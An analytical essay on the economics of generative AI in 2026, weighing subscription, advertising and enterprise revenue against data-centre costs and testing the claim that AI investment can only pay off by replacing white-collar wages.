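Asking people what they would pay for a service gives unreliable answers, so economists often ask them to choose between concrete offers. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) asked Americans whether they would keep generative AI for a month or give it up for a payment, which varied in size. On average, people wanted $98 to go without it for the month. Across about 82 million adult users, that is a benefit of roughly $97 billion a year. The main American providers had about $7 billion in US revenue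 from these tools in 2024.

The $98 is more than a seller could charge. People usually ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. More importantly, the experiment took away every generative AI service at once, while someone who refuses one company's price increase loses only that company's service. Suppose someone values ChatGPT at $98 a month and Gemini at $95. If Gemini is free, the most that person will pay for ChatGPT is $3 a month, because switching loses them only $3 of value. The user keeps the other $95 of benefit, and the $3 limit would stay the same if both services became more valuable by the same amount.

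Eleven in twelve people who use ChatGPT are on the free version, and OpenAI expected most Plus subscribers to switch to an $8-a-month plan with fewer features when it became available. A small group will pay far more. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, writes that the $200-a-month Pro plan costs ten times what the firm had thought was the maximum price for consumer software. A million people on that plan would pay $2.4 billion a year, more than the 9 million Plus subscribers in OpenAI's forecast would pay together.

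Subscription revenue also depends on how long customers stay, but OpenAI doesn't publish its cancellation rate. If 5% of 100 million subscribers left every month, OpenAI would need 5 million new ones a month to replace them. The average subscriber would stay for 20 months and pay $400 in total on Plus. At a 10% rate, the average subscriber would stay for 10 months and pay $200.

### Advertising in chatbots

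OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, first to Americans on the free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the system picks an advertisement that fits the current conversation and, in some countries and depending on the user's settings, also draws on the user's wider activity. OpenAI labels the advertisements, keeps them apart from the answers and says they don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Most campaigns now use bids for clicks or for results such as purchases. OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl commercial that Claude would stay free of advertising.

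By the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising ran in more than 40 countries and had reached a run-rate of $1 billion a year, or a little under $1 per weekly user. The run-rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Those rates are about $1.70 and $2.50 per weekly user, though the $3 billion rate may only reflect a busy shopping week.

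Meta earned $57.03 per user in 2025, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*. Google's advertising revenue that year was $294.69 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*. If four billion people use Google's services, that is about $74 per user.

ChatGPT's advertising is new, so some of the gap with Meta in advertising revenue per user should close. OpenAI reportedly charged $60 per thousand views at first. At that price, it could match Meta by showing each user fewer than three advertisements a day. Mobile Dev Memo doubts that the price could hold if OpenAI showed many more. At $10 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show each user about 16 a day, which could drive people to another chatbot. EMARKETER's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* already describes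 users' feelings about chatbot advertising as mixed.

OpenAI's forecasts assume that it can solve this problem quickly. In April, Mills reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $25 billion in 2028 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. The 2030 figure is about $36 per user. Mobile Dev Memo quotes an OpenAI target of $60 per user, which would match the revenue forecast only if about 1.7 billion users saw advertisements. OpenAI also forecasts 306 million consumer subscribers in 2030. If each paid $8 a month, it would take in about $130 billion from consumers that year, more than three-quarters of it from advertising.

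The research firm Emarketer expects $5.41 billion of ChatGPT advertising in 2030, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*. That looks too low, since the run rate had already reached $2 billion before the holidays. OpenAI's own forecast looks too high. The run rate was only $1 billion at the end of August, so advertising will probably bring in less than $1 billion in 2026, well short of the planned $2.5 billion. Digiday calculated in September that OpenAI's advertising would have to grow by about 216% a year to reach $100 billion. So far it has grown faster than that, but from a very small base.

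### Is it new money?

Google and Facebook built their advertising businesses while companies were moving their budgets from print and television to the internet. Digital advertising took less than 5% of marketing budgets in 2001 and takes more than 70% now (Battelle, 2026, *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*). Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together take 63% of digital spending. OpenAI therefore has to win much of its ad revenue from competitors with more data and money. Battelle estimates that even if OpenAI matched Google's first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its own forecast.

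Emarketer also forecasts a shift within an existing market. It expects advertisements in AI search to grow from 0.7% of American search advertising to 13.6% by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). For now, many advertisers pay for ChatGPT advertisements from experimental budgets. An executive at a measurement company, quoted by AdExchanger, expects this to continue until advertisers can tell whether the advertisements lead to later purchases.

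It doesn't matter to OpenAI's investors whether its revenue is taken from Google, but it matters for the industry's total spending, because Google is one of the largest builders of data centres and pays for them partly with its search profits. OpenAI's $100 billion would equal about a fifth of what Google and Meta earned from advertising in 2025. If half of it came from those two companies, the industry would gain only $50 billion. Google likewise gains from advertisements beside its AI answers only if they earn more than the ordinary search results would have.

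Chatbot advertising could still enlarge the market by reaching buyers whom search advertisements miss. OpenAI cites an online shop that made $3 in sales for every dollar it spent on ChatGPT advertisements over 28 days. Some of those sales would have happened without the advertisements, and the figure doesn't separate them out.

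## Businesses: what they buy and what they get for it

Businesses bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue and most of Anthropic's. Unlike most consumers, they expect AI to earn back what it costs.

### One employee who costs $100,000

An AI tool is worth buying if the work it saves or adds is worth more than its price plus the cost of checking its output, connecting it to the firm's systems and reorganising work around it. For a tool that saves time, the sum is:

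yearly gain = cost of the worker × share of time saved after checking × share of that time put to use − AI bill − cost of integrating and reorganising

Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year, benefits included, and uses an AI assistant priced at $50 a month. The assistant saves 7% of the employee's hours, but checking and correcting its work takes 2%. The remaining 5% is about two hours a week, and the employee spends half of that on useful work. Training and integration cost the firm $1,000 a year.

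| Item | Per year |
|---|---|
| Time the assistant saves | +$7,000 |
| Time spent checking and correcting | –$2,000 |
| Freed time that produces nothing useful | –$2,500 |
| AI bill | –$600 |
| Training, integration and reorganising | –$1,000 |
| Gain to the firm | +$900 |

The result depends mostly on what the employee does with the two hours. If all of that time went into useful work, the firm would gain $3,400. If only a quarter did, it would lose $350. The salary stays the same either way, so the firm gets the money only if it sells more or pays for fewer hours.

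A 5% saving in working time is realistic. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It found that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026 and that this saved 2.2% of all working hours, or about 4.9% of the users' own hours. Ivanova (2025) describes Danish research that linked AI use to company records and found an average saving of 3%. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies, who reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Tom's Hardware. However, OpenAI has an interest in a high figure, and workers are poor judges of their own speed.

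With the other assumptions unchanged, each estimate sets a limit on what a firm should pay for the $100,000 employee's AI:

| Source of the estimate | Time saved | Value if half is put to use | Highest worthwhile AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish company records | 3% | $1,500 a year | $42 a month |
| American users, May 2026 | 4.9% | $2,430 a year | $120 a month |
| OpenAI's survey, low end | 8.3% | $4,170 a year | $264 a month |
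| OpenAI's survey, high end | 12.5% | $6,250 a year | $438 a month |

A $20 subscription is below all of these limits, so firms risk little by buying one for every employee. An agent that uses $500 of tokens a month exceeds them all, and is worth paying for only if it saves much more time or the employee costs much more.

### Many users, few heavy ones

A quarter of American business establishments now use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures from a Goldman Sachs report cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Current use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth has slowed at establishments with fewer than ten employees.

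Surveys of larger firms give much higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026 said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. The Census Bureau counts each establishment once, whatever its size, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. A Census working paper found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers, so they were larger than average, according to The Culled Criterion's AI-assisted news article *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

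A firm can count as an AI user without paying for AI, since its employees may use free chatbots. Most workers also use AI lightly. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and 8% to 17% in every other industry. The GenAI Adoption Tracker estimates that Americans spend 6.3% of their working hours using AI.

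Sellers therefore depend on a minority of heavy users. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the heaviest-using 10% of business customers generate 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers. If all the others were typical and every firm had the same number of active users, that top 10% would generate almost half of all tokens.

Existing customers are also using much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew sevenfold, and fourfold among firms that had signed up by the start of that period. Public companies that bought it had median revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for those that did not. Larger customers used it less per employee,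 so the biggest firms may still have a lot of room to use more.

### Why coding comes first

Businesses appear to spend far more on AI for coding than for other specialised work, though nobody publishes a full breakdown by type of use. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent about $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, more than half of their spending on AI tools made for a single department. IT, marketing and customer service each accounted for about a tenth. Menlo estimated that companies spent about $8 billion on general assistants, which any employee can use.

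Agents have since made coding a much larger use of AI. Until March 2026, ChatGPT and similar chat tools generated the vast majority of OpenAI's output for enterprise customers. By June, Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, generated 64% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. That figure is a share of tokens, not spending, and some customers use Codex for work other than programming. In March, 37% of Claude's tokens went to computing and mathematics, according to Anthropic figures cited in SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output*.

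A small number of people account for all this use. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp's article on a Gallup survey, reports that 51% of American workers who use AI use it for writing and editing, and only 16% for help with code. But one coding job can use millions of tokens, while an email takes a few hundred.

Programmers can also check much of the work with little effort. They write tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check its results. An agent can run the tests itself, read the errors and try again before a person looks at the code. Lawyers can't check a contract this way, so somebody has to read it. But tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for, so code that is insecure or hard to maintain can pass and cost the firm money later.

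Programmers' high pay makes each saved hour worth more. Suppose a programmer costs $250,000 a year and AI saves 15% of their time after checking. If half of that time goes into useful work and integration costs $1,000, the firm can justify an AI bill of almost $1,500 a month, about twelve times the limit for the $100,000 employee who saves 5%. Workers' own reports loosely fit this pattern. In Gallup's survey, 77% of those who use AI for coding said it had improved their productivity, compared with 68% of those who use it for writing.

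Coding alone is unlikely to pay for the data centres. At $1,500 a month each, or $18,000 a year, about 22 million to 31 million programmers would be needed to bring in the $390 billion to $560 billion a year that AI equipment bought through 2026 has to earn. That is several times the number who work in the United States, and programmers in most other countries are paid far less.

### What firms get back

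Randomised trials of AI often find that it saves a lot of time on single tasks. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave 453 college-educated people tasks typical of their occupations and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher.

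Results for programmers are more mixed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, covering 4,867 programmers, and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In early 2025 the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Both results come from tools much weaker than today's agents. METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools and saw signs of a speed-up in 2026. It couldn't measure the effect reliably because many programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI, which is evidence that they value the tools.

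AI saves a lot of time in trials but little across a whole job, because workers do most of their work without it. Americans spend 6.3% of their working hours using AI and save 2.2%, so the same work would have taken 8.5% of their hours without it. That is a saving of about a quarter on those tasks, close to the trial results.

Hardly any of this shows up in company accounts yet. Wells cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which just under 70% of firms used AI but 89% reported no effect on productivity. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, according to Fortune (2026). That gain would be worth roughly $1,400 a year for the $100,000 employee, or $117 a month, before any other costs.

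Reports of "no effect" are weak evidence against small gains, because a firm can't easily distinguish a 1% improvement from the effects of changes in prices, staff and orders. They are stronger evidence that few firms had seen large gains.

In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as in 2025, although the share whose organisations were using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% credited AI with at least 5% of profit and also called its value significant. These figures are the respondents' own judgements, since no accounting rule separates AI's contribution from everything else. Tinkoff and colleagues found that these respondents' organisations spend more on AI and are much more likely to have redesigned their work around it, but that may be because successful firms have more money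 to spend on both.

The consulting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, according to People Matters. Of these, 56% said they had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% said they had seen both.

Executives may also misjudge what their staff get from the tools. People Matters reports that in another survey, of 5,000 white-collar workers by the company Section, 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, against 2% of non-managers. Among non-managers, 40% said it saved them no time. Yet executives in the four-country survey used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. The two surveys covered different executives, but the people who approve AI budgets may be relying on unusually favourable impressions.

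In August 2026, *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to a table showing no significant link between a company's revenue per employee and how much its employees use ChatGPT. The table comes from an OpenAI paper by Chatterji and colleagues, who matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of several hundred American public companies. Because the revenue figures are from before the period of ChatGPT use, the table tests whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use AI more heavily. It does not test whether AI raised their revenue, and Forlini's article now includes a correction on this point.

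Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that already had higher revenue per employee were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, so simple comparisons between users and non-users are misleading. OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors. Forlini fairly asks why OpenAI did not measure how customers' revenue changed after they adopted ChatGPT.

### Gains that come late or go uncounted

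Economists who expect larger returns argue that firms need time to reorganise before a new technology pays off. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that for every dollar firms invest in technology, they are likely to spend another $9 or $10 on training staff and redesigning their work, according to Wells. Most of that spending produces nothing that statisticians count as output, so measured productivity can fall at first and rise later, a pattern Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve.

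If that ratio applied to the $100,000 employee, the firm would pay a one-off cost of about $5,400 on top of the $600 AI bill, instead of $1,000 a year. It would gain $1,900 a year after paying the AI bill, so it would need almost three years to recover the one-off cost. Under this theory, agents should produce poor results in 2026 because most firms have only just begun to use them. The theory is less convincing for chatbots, which firms have been able to buy since 2023.

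American output per hour rose 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. That is consistent with a recovery but is weak evidence of one, because a single good year can have many causes. Other economists expect less from AI. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put the productivity gain over ten years at under 0.55%, and Alexander Arnon of the Wharton School later estimated 1.5% by 2035. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, those gains would be worth about $170 billion and $470 billion a year. Both forecasts rest on judgements about which tasks AI can do, and models have improved a great deal since 2024.

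SemiAnalysis makes a different argument, that much of AI's output is missing from economic statistics. If a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of tokens and does the same work itself, GDP falls by $9,990 even though the work still gets done. This happens because statisticians measure most services by what customers pay, since services such as legal advice have no natural unit to count, as screws do. SemiAnalysis calls the missing work "dark output".

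This is a good reason to distrust national statistics on AI, but it doesn't explain the survey results. A firm that replaced a $10,000 bill with a $10 one would make $9,990 more profit, and its finance director would notice. Competition is a better explanation. If every firm in an industry makes the same saving, they may have to cut their prices, and the benefit goes to their customers.

Dark output also includes work that nobody would have paid for before. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2, so people run one before every project. The reviews may be useful, but a firm that never bought them at $2,000 saves nothing, and can easily cut them if it has to spend less on AI.

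### Overspent budgets and spending caps

Some firms have found that successful AI tools can cost more than they planned. *AI Compute Costs Exceed Workforce Costs, Nvidia Executive Says*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying that the budget he expected to need was "blown away already" after the company adopted coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The Nvidia executive, Bryan Catanzaro, said that his team's computing costs far more than its employees do. His team does AI research at a company that makes AI chips, so it is not a typical buyer.

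By June 2026 Uber had capped AI spending at $1,500 per seat, according to a headline that Rework's *AI Is Everywhere at Work* lists. If that is a monthly limit, it is about what the calculation above would justify for a programmer who costs $250,000 and saves 15% of their time. The cap is partly bad news for sellers, because it means employees wanted to use more AI than Uber thought worthwhile, but it still allows a bill far larger than any office software licence.

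Falling prices have not prevented overruns. According to another headline on Rework's list, token prices fell by 67% in a year while bills rose. The firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 used four times as many tokens nine months later. If a customer paid by the token and quadrupled its use, its bill would still rise by about a third after a 67% price cut.

One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs, including tokens, had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. The share was highest in technology, at 25%. The most successful users reported limits on coding agents about three times as often as everyone else, which suggests the limits come more from heavy use than from disappointment. Firms can control costs by sending routine work to cheaper open-weight models, as Airbnb and DoorDash have done.

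In the same survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment over the next year. But only 36% of respondents outside the most successful group expected an increase of 10% or more, and 10% is far less than the growth that AI developers have reported. Either a few heavy buyers account for most of that growth, or firms will again spend more than they planned.

### How far IT budgets could stretch

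Firms usually pay for AI from their technology budgets first. Early in 2026 Gartner forecast that global IT spending that year would be about $6.15 trillion. Much of that could never go to AI services, because it includes phones, telecommunications and the equipment that hyperscalers buy for their data centres. The $1.4 trillion for software and $1.9 trillion for IT services are a better guide to the spending AI could compete for.

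| AI sales | Amount per year | Share of $3.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 | About $150 billion | 5% |
| Needed by owners of the equipment bought through 2026 | $390–560 billion | 12–17% |
| Needed from end customers if 30% reaches the owners | $1.3–1.9 trillion | 39–57% |

The bottom row overstates what businesses would have to pay, since consumers and advertisers will pay part of it. The range still shows how much that amount depends on the share that application companies and model developers keep.

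In McKinsey's survey, 28% of respondents said their organisation spends more than 10% of its technology budget on AI. If every firm spent 10% of its software and services budget on AI, the total would be about $330 billion a year, though some of that would pay for consultants and the firms' own servers rather than for AI services.

Spending on AI can also replace spending on other software. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. If a firm drops a $100,000 package and spends $20,000 on tokens to build and maintain a replacement, AI sales rise by $20,000 and the firm has $80,000 left, which it may keep or spend on more AI. If the old package ran on Claude or GPT, its maker will buy fewer tokens, so AI developers will gain less than $20,000.

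Michael Chui of McKinsey expects spending on chatbots and agents to follow different patterns. Firms increasingly treat chatbots as an ordinary business expense, like email and office software, so spending on them will tend to follow the number of employees. Spending on agents is not limited in this way, because one employee can run many of them at once. But a firm that wants to spend a fifth or more of its technology budget on agents must cut other IT spending or find the money elsewhere. This is consistent with Bain's conclusion that AI needs to create new sources of growth.

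## The argument that the money must come from white-collar wages

Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $150 billion a year, and most estimates of the revenue the industry needs are several times higher. Some people conclude that the difference can only come from office workers' pay. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made this case on Bloomberg television in October 2025. When the interviewer asked whether the investment could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton replied "I believe that it can't" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). In November he was more cautious, calling AI that does people's work more cheaply "one of the main sources of money" for data centres, according to Fortune.

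The full argument has five premises, which different people have supplied:

1. The investment requires more revenue than consumers, advertisers and IT budgets can provide. Bain estimated in 2025 that even large shifts in company budgets would leave a shortfall.
2. Wages are the only pool of money large enough to make up the difference. Hinton thinks job replacement is "where the big money is going to be". Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, sizes its market by adding up everyone's pay: about $18 trillion a year in the United States, according to Fortune, and $60 trillion worldwide. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* adds that white-collar work is its immediate focus.
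3. AI can do much office work more cheaply than people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes.
4. Employers will then cut payroll, and not merely produce more with the same staff. Amodei also doubts that new jobs will fully replace the lost ones.
5. Providers can charge a large part of the wage they save. Sequoia's *Services*, an essay by the venture capitalist Julien Bek, advises start-ups to sell finished work instead of software because companies spend far more on the work.

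The investment can pay off without mass replacement of workers if other budgets are large enough or AI creates enough new income. Replacing workers won't pay for the data centres if AI can't do the work, if employers keep their staff, or if providers collect only a small share of each wage.

### The jobs formula

The number of jobs that AI would have to replace follows from the revenue required:

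jobs replaced = required revenue / (yearly wage × share of the wage that providers collect)

Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, starts from the premise that AI providers must collect $2.5 trillion a year. That equals the full wages of 25 million jobs paying $100,000 each, or a tenth of the wages of 250 million such jobs. American employers have 159 million people on their payrolls.

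Press accounts mostly repeated the higher figure. The headline and web address of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) present replacing 250 million jobs as the only solution. *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) equates $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each, but those jobs would pay $25 trillion in total. The figures match only if AI providers collect a tenth of those wages, an assumption Blake leaves out.

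The table applies the formula to other estimates of the revenue required, still at $100,000 per job:

| Revenue required per year | Providers collect 100% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion (owners of equipment bought through 2026) | 5 million | 17 million | 50 million | 167 million |
| $1.6 trillion (their customers, if 30% reaches the owners) | 16 million | 53 million | 160 million | 533 million |
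| $2.5 trillion (Ivezic) | 25 million | 83 million | 250 million | 833 million |
| $3.55 trillion (Van Nieuwerburgh) | 36 million | 118 million | 355 million | 1.2 billion |
| $6 trillion (Bain) | 60 million | 200 million | 600 million | 2 billion |

The number of jobs depends more on the share that providers collect than on the revenue estimate. Moving from the smallest revenue requirement to the largest multiplies that number by 12, and moving from the left-hand column to the right-hand column multiplies it by 33.

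The formula overstates the number of jobs in one respect, because it assumes that all the revenue comes from replaced workers. Suppose consumers and advertisers paid $130 billion a year, as OpenAI forecasts for its own services in 2030, and firms spent $330 billion on AI, a tenth of their software and IT services budgets. That would leave about $2 trillion of Ivezic's $2.5 trillion to come from replaced workers, and the higher figure would fall from 250 million jobs to 204 million.

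### How large the wage pool is

Comparing 250 million jobs with 159 million is misleading because the 159 million include nurses, cooks and builders, most of whom earn much less than $100,000, and because AI companies also sell outside the United States. Comparing sums of money is easier, since the pay that AI must replace equals the required revenue divided by the share of that pay that providers collect.

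Mechanize's $18 trillion is close to 60% of American GDP, so it probably includes benefits and the income of the self-employed. Wages alone are much lower. Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026) cites an estimate that 11.7% of American wages is about $1.2 trillion, which implies a total of about $10.3 trillion.

Office workers earn somewhat less than half of all American wages. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational wage survey for May 2023, managers, business and finance staff, computing staff, engineers, legal staff and office support workers held about 48 million jobs and earned about $4.3 trillion, or roughly $89,000 per job. SmarterX's *The Next Trillion-Dollar Company Won't Sell Software. It Will Sell the Work* puts knowledge workers' pay at $4 trillion to $5 trillion. Ivezic's figure of $100,000 is therefore reasonable for an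 American office worker, especially after three years of pay rises.

World white-collar pay is harder to estimate. Poorer countries have fewer office jobs, so the American share is too high for the world. If office workers earn a third of Mechanize's $60 trillion, which is a guess, the world pool is about $20 trillion.

| Share of the wage providers collect | Pay replaced to raise $2.5 trillion | Compared with US white-collar pay ($4.5 trillion) | Compared with world white-collar pay ($20 trillion) |
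|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.5 trillion | 56% | 13% |
| 30% | $8.3 trillion | 185% | 42% |
| 10% | $25 trillion | 556% | 125% |

American office workers' wages would cover the sum only if AI replaced nearly all of those workers and providers collected more than half of each replaced wage. Worldwide, if providers collected 30%, AI would have to replace more than two-fifths of all white-collar pay. If they collected 10%, replacing all of it would not raise enough.

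PIMCO made a similar comparison using the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In its scenario, AI's only benefit is to cut labour costs, and $1.2 trillion a year moves from workers to the owners of capital. This would lower the American labour share by 4 percentage points. The share fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when outsourcing shrank American manufacturing.

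On the same basis, Ivezic's $2.5 trillion would lower the labour share by 8 points if all of it came from American pay. PIMCO's calculation also assumes that AI companies receive everything workers lose. If the companies collected only 30%, payroll would have to fall by $4 trillion for them to receive $1.2 trillion, although some of the other $2.8 trillion would reach consumers as lower prices. A 4-point fall is therefore the smallest change consistent with PIMCO's assumptions.

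### Whether other money could be enough

The larger revenue estimates support the claim that existing budgets are too small. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) estimated that AI would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. According to IT Brief New Zealand, that estimate already made the generous assumptions that American firms would move all their on-premises IT spending to the cloud and reinvest what AI saved them in sales, marketing and research. Some of those savings would presumably come from payroll, so Bain found a shortfall even after counting part of the wage pool.

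Capex Watch's *The Trillion-Dollar Capex Bet* (2026), an online model of hyperscaler spending, puts the minimum revenue AI will need by 2030 at about $1.3 trillion a year. That is 9.6 times the combined sales of Microsoft's Office software, LinkedIn and business applications, a business that took Microsoft four decades to build and had sales of $135.3 billion in the year to March 2026.

The claim is weaker for the $390 billion to $560 billion that owners need for equipment bought through 2026. The $460 billion from consumers, advertisers and IT budgets in the example above could cover the lower part of that range, but only if nearly all of it reached the owners. At a 30% share, they would get $138 billion.

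Even if existing budgets are too small, the money needn't come from wages, because AI could create new income. PIMCO reached this conclusion from its own calculation, arguing that company valuations assume AI will generate new ideas and products. Business Standard's *Bain* (2026) reports that Bain also expects much of the value behind its $6 trillion estimate to come from innovation, so people who cite that figure as proof that AI must replace workers contradict Bain's own conclusion.

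Sequoia's essay gives modest examples of new income. Most large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20% of suppliers, because negotiating with the rest would cost too much in staff time, and they lose 2% to 5% of their purchasing budgets through poorly managed contracts. A company that buys $1 billion of supplies a year would lose $20 million to $50 million. An AI service that recovered half of that could charge several million dollars without replacing anyone. The essay also notes that the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for accounting has grown, so AI could do work that firms can't find people for. At $100,000 each, those vacancies come to $34 billion a year.

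Wachter and Wachter estimate that, if the last dollar invested only just breaks even, current spending implies that investors expect productivity to rise about 2.7-fold soon. Growth on that scale could easily cover the cost of the data centres without reducing total pay. But the Wachters calculate the growth that would justify the spending, which isn't evidence that the growth will happen.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work forwards from assumptions about what AI will be able to do. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, so a seller of AI paid for it. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the resulting American GDP for January 2030, which makes it possible to compare the new output with the revenue required:

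| Scenario | US GDP, January 2030 | Extra output due to AI | $1.6 trillion as a share of it | $2.5 trillion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | – | – | – |
| Modest change | $34.10 trillion | $0.54 trillion | 296% | 463% |
| Substantial change | $36.34 trillion | $2.78 trillion | 58% | 90% |
| Extreme change | $44.44 trillion | $10.88 trillion | 15% | 23% |

In the modest scenario, new American output can't cover either sum. In the substantial scenario it can, but AI companies would have to collect more than half of it, which competition makes unlikely. Customers would keep most of the benefit only in the extreme scenario. Sales to other countries would make the sums easier to cover in all three scenarios.

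The substantial scenario is also closest to what the median American expects, according to a survey in the same paper. In that scenario, GDP is 8% higher by 2030 and employment in cognitive work is 4% lower. Four per cent of the 48 million office jobs above is about two million, though the paper probably defines cognitive work more broadly. At $100,000 each, those jobs are worth $200 billion, a small fraction of the $2.78 trillion of extra output. If that scenario is right, most of AI's value will come from producing more, and replaced wages will be a minor source of revenue.

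### Whether AI can do the work cheaply enough

There is strong evidence that AI can do individual tasks well. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which took people about seven hours each to complete. On 220 of the tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. Developers have since released better models.

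White-collar workers also have to decide which tasks are worth doing and answer for the results. Sequoia's essay separates "intelligence" (following complicated rules) from "judgement". The essay predicts that AI will take over the rule-following first and learn judgement later from the data it collects on the job. Tawil describes a group of researchers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect this to take decades because AI still fails on unusual cases and companies are slow to reorganise. Even if they are wrong about AI's eventual abilities, a ten-year delay would outlast the chips that companies are buying now.

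The MIT-led research found that the skills of current AI overlap with work worth $1.2 trillion, or 11.7% of the American wage bill. That is less than half of Ivezic's requirement, though the estimate covers only the United States and the AI of 2025. The overlap is a loose upper limit on how much of this work AI could replace, since workers may also need several skills that AI lacks.

The value of AI work depends on what AI costs as well as what it can do. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports an October estimate that cost-effective use of AI on selected tasks would be worth $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. When McKinsey assumed 30% higher AI costs, the value fell 34% to $1.67 trillion, presumably because AI would no longer be the cheaper choice for many tasks.

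McKinsey's total almost equals Ivezic's $2.5 trillion. If McKinsey's total measures the benefit before customers pay for AI, providers would have to collect all of it, and customers would gain nothing by buying. If it measures what customers have left after paying, there is more room for provider revenue, but sensitivity to cost is still a problem for the argument, because providers need high prices to earn a large share of each wage, and high prices reduce the number of jobs for which AI makes sense.

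### Cutting payroll or producing more

Suppose AI lets an accounts department do its work in half the time. The company can dismiss half the staff, or it can keep them all and do twice as much. The choice depends on whether anyone wants the extra work. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one supervisor. The tills are cheaper to run, but customers don't buy more groceries as a result, so three jobs disappear. Software is different because most companies want many programs they can't afford.

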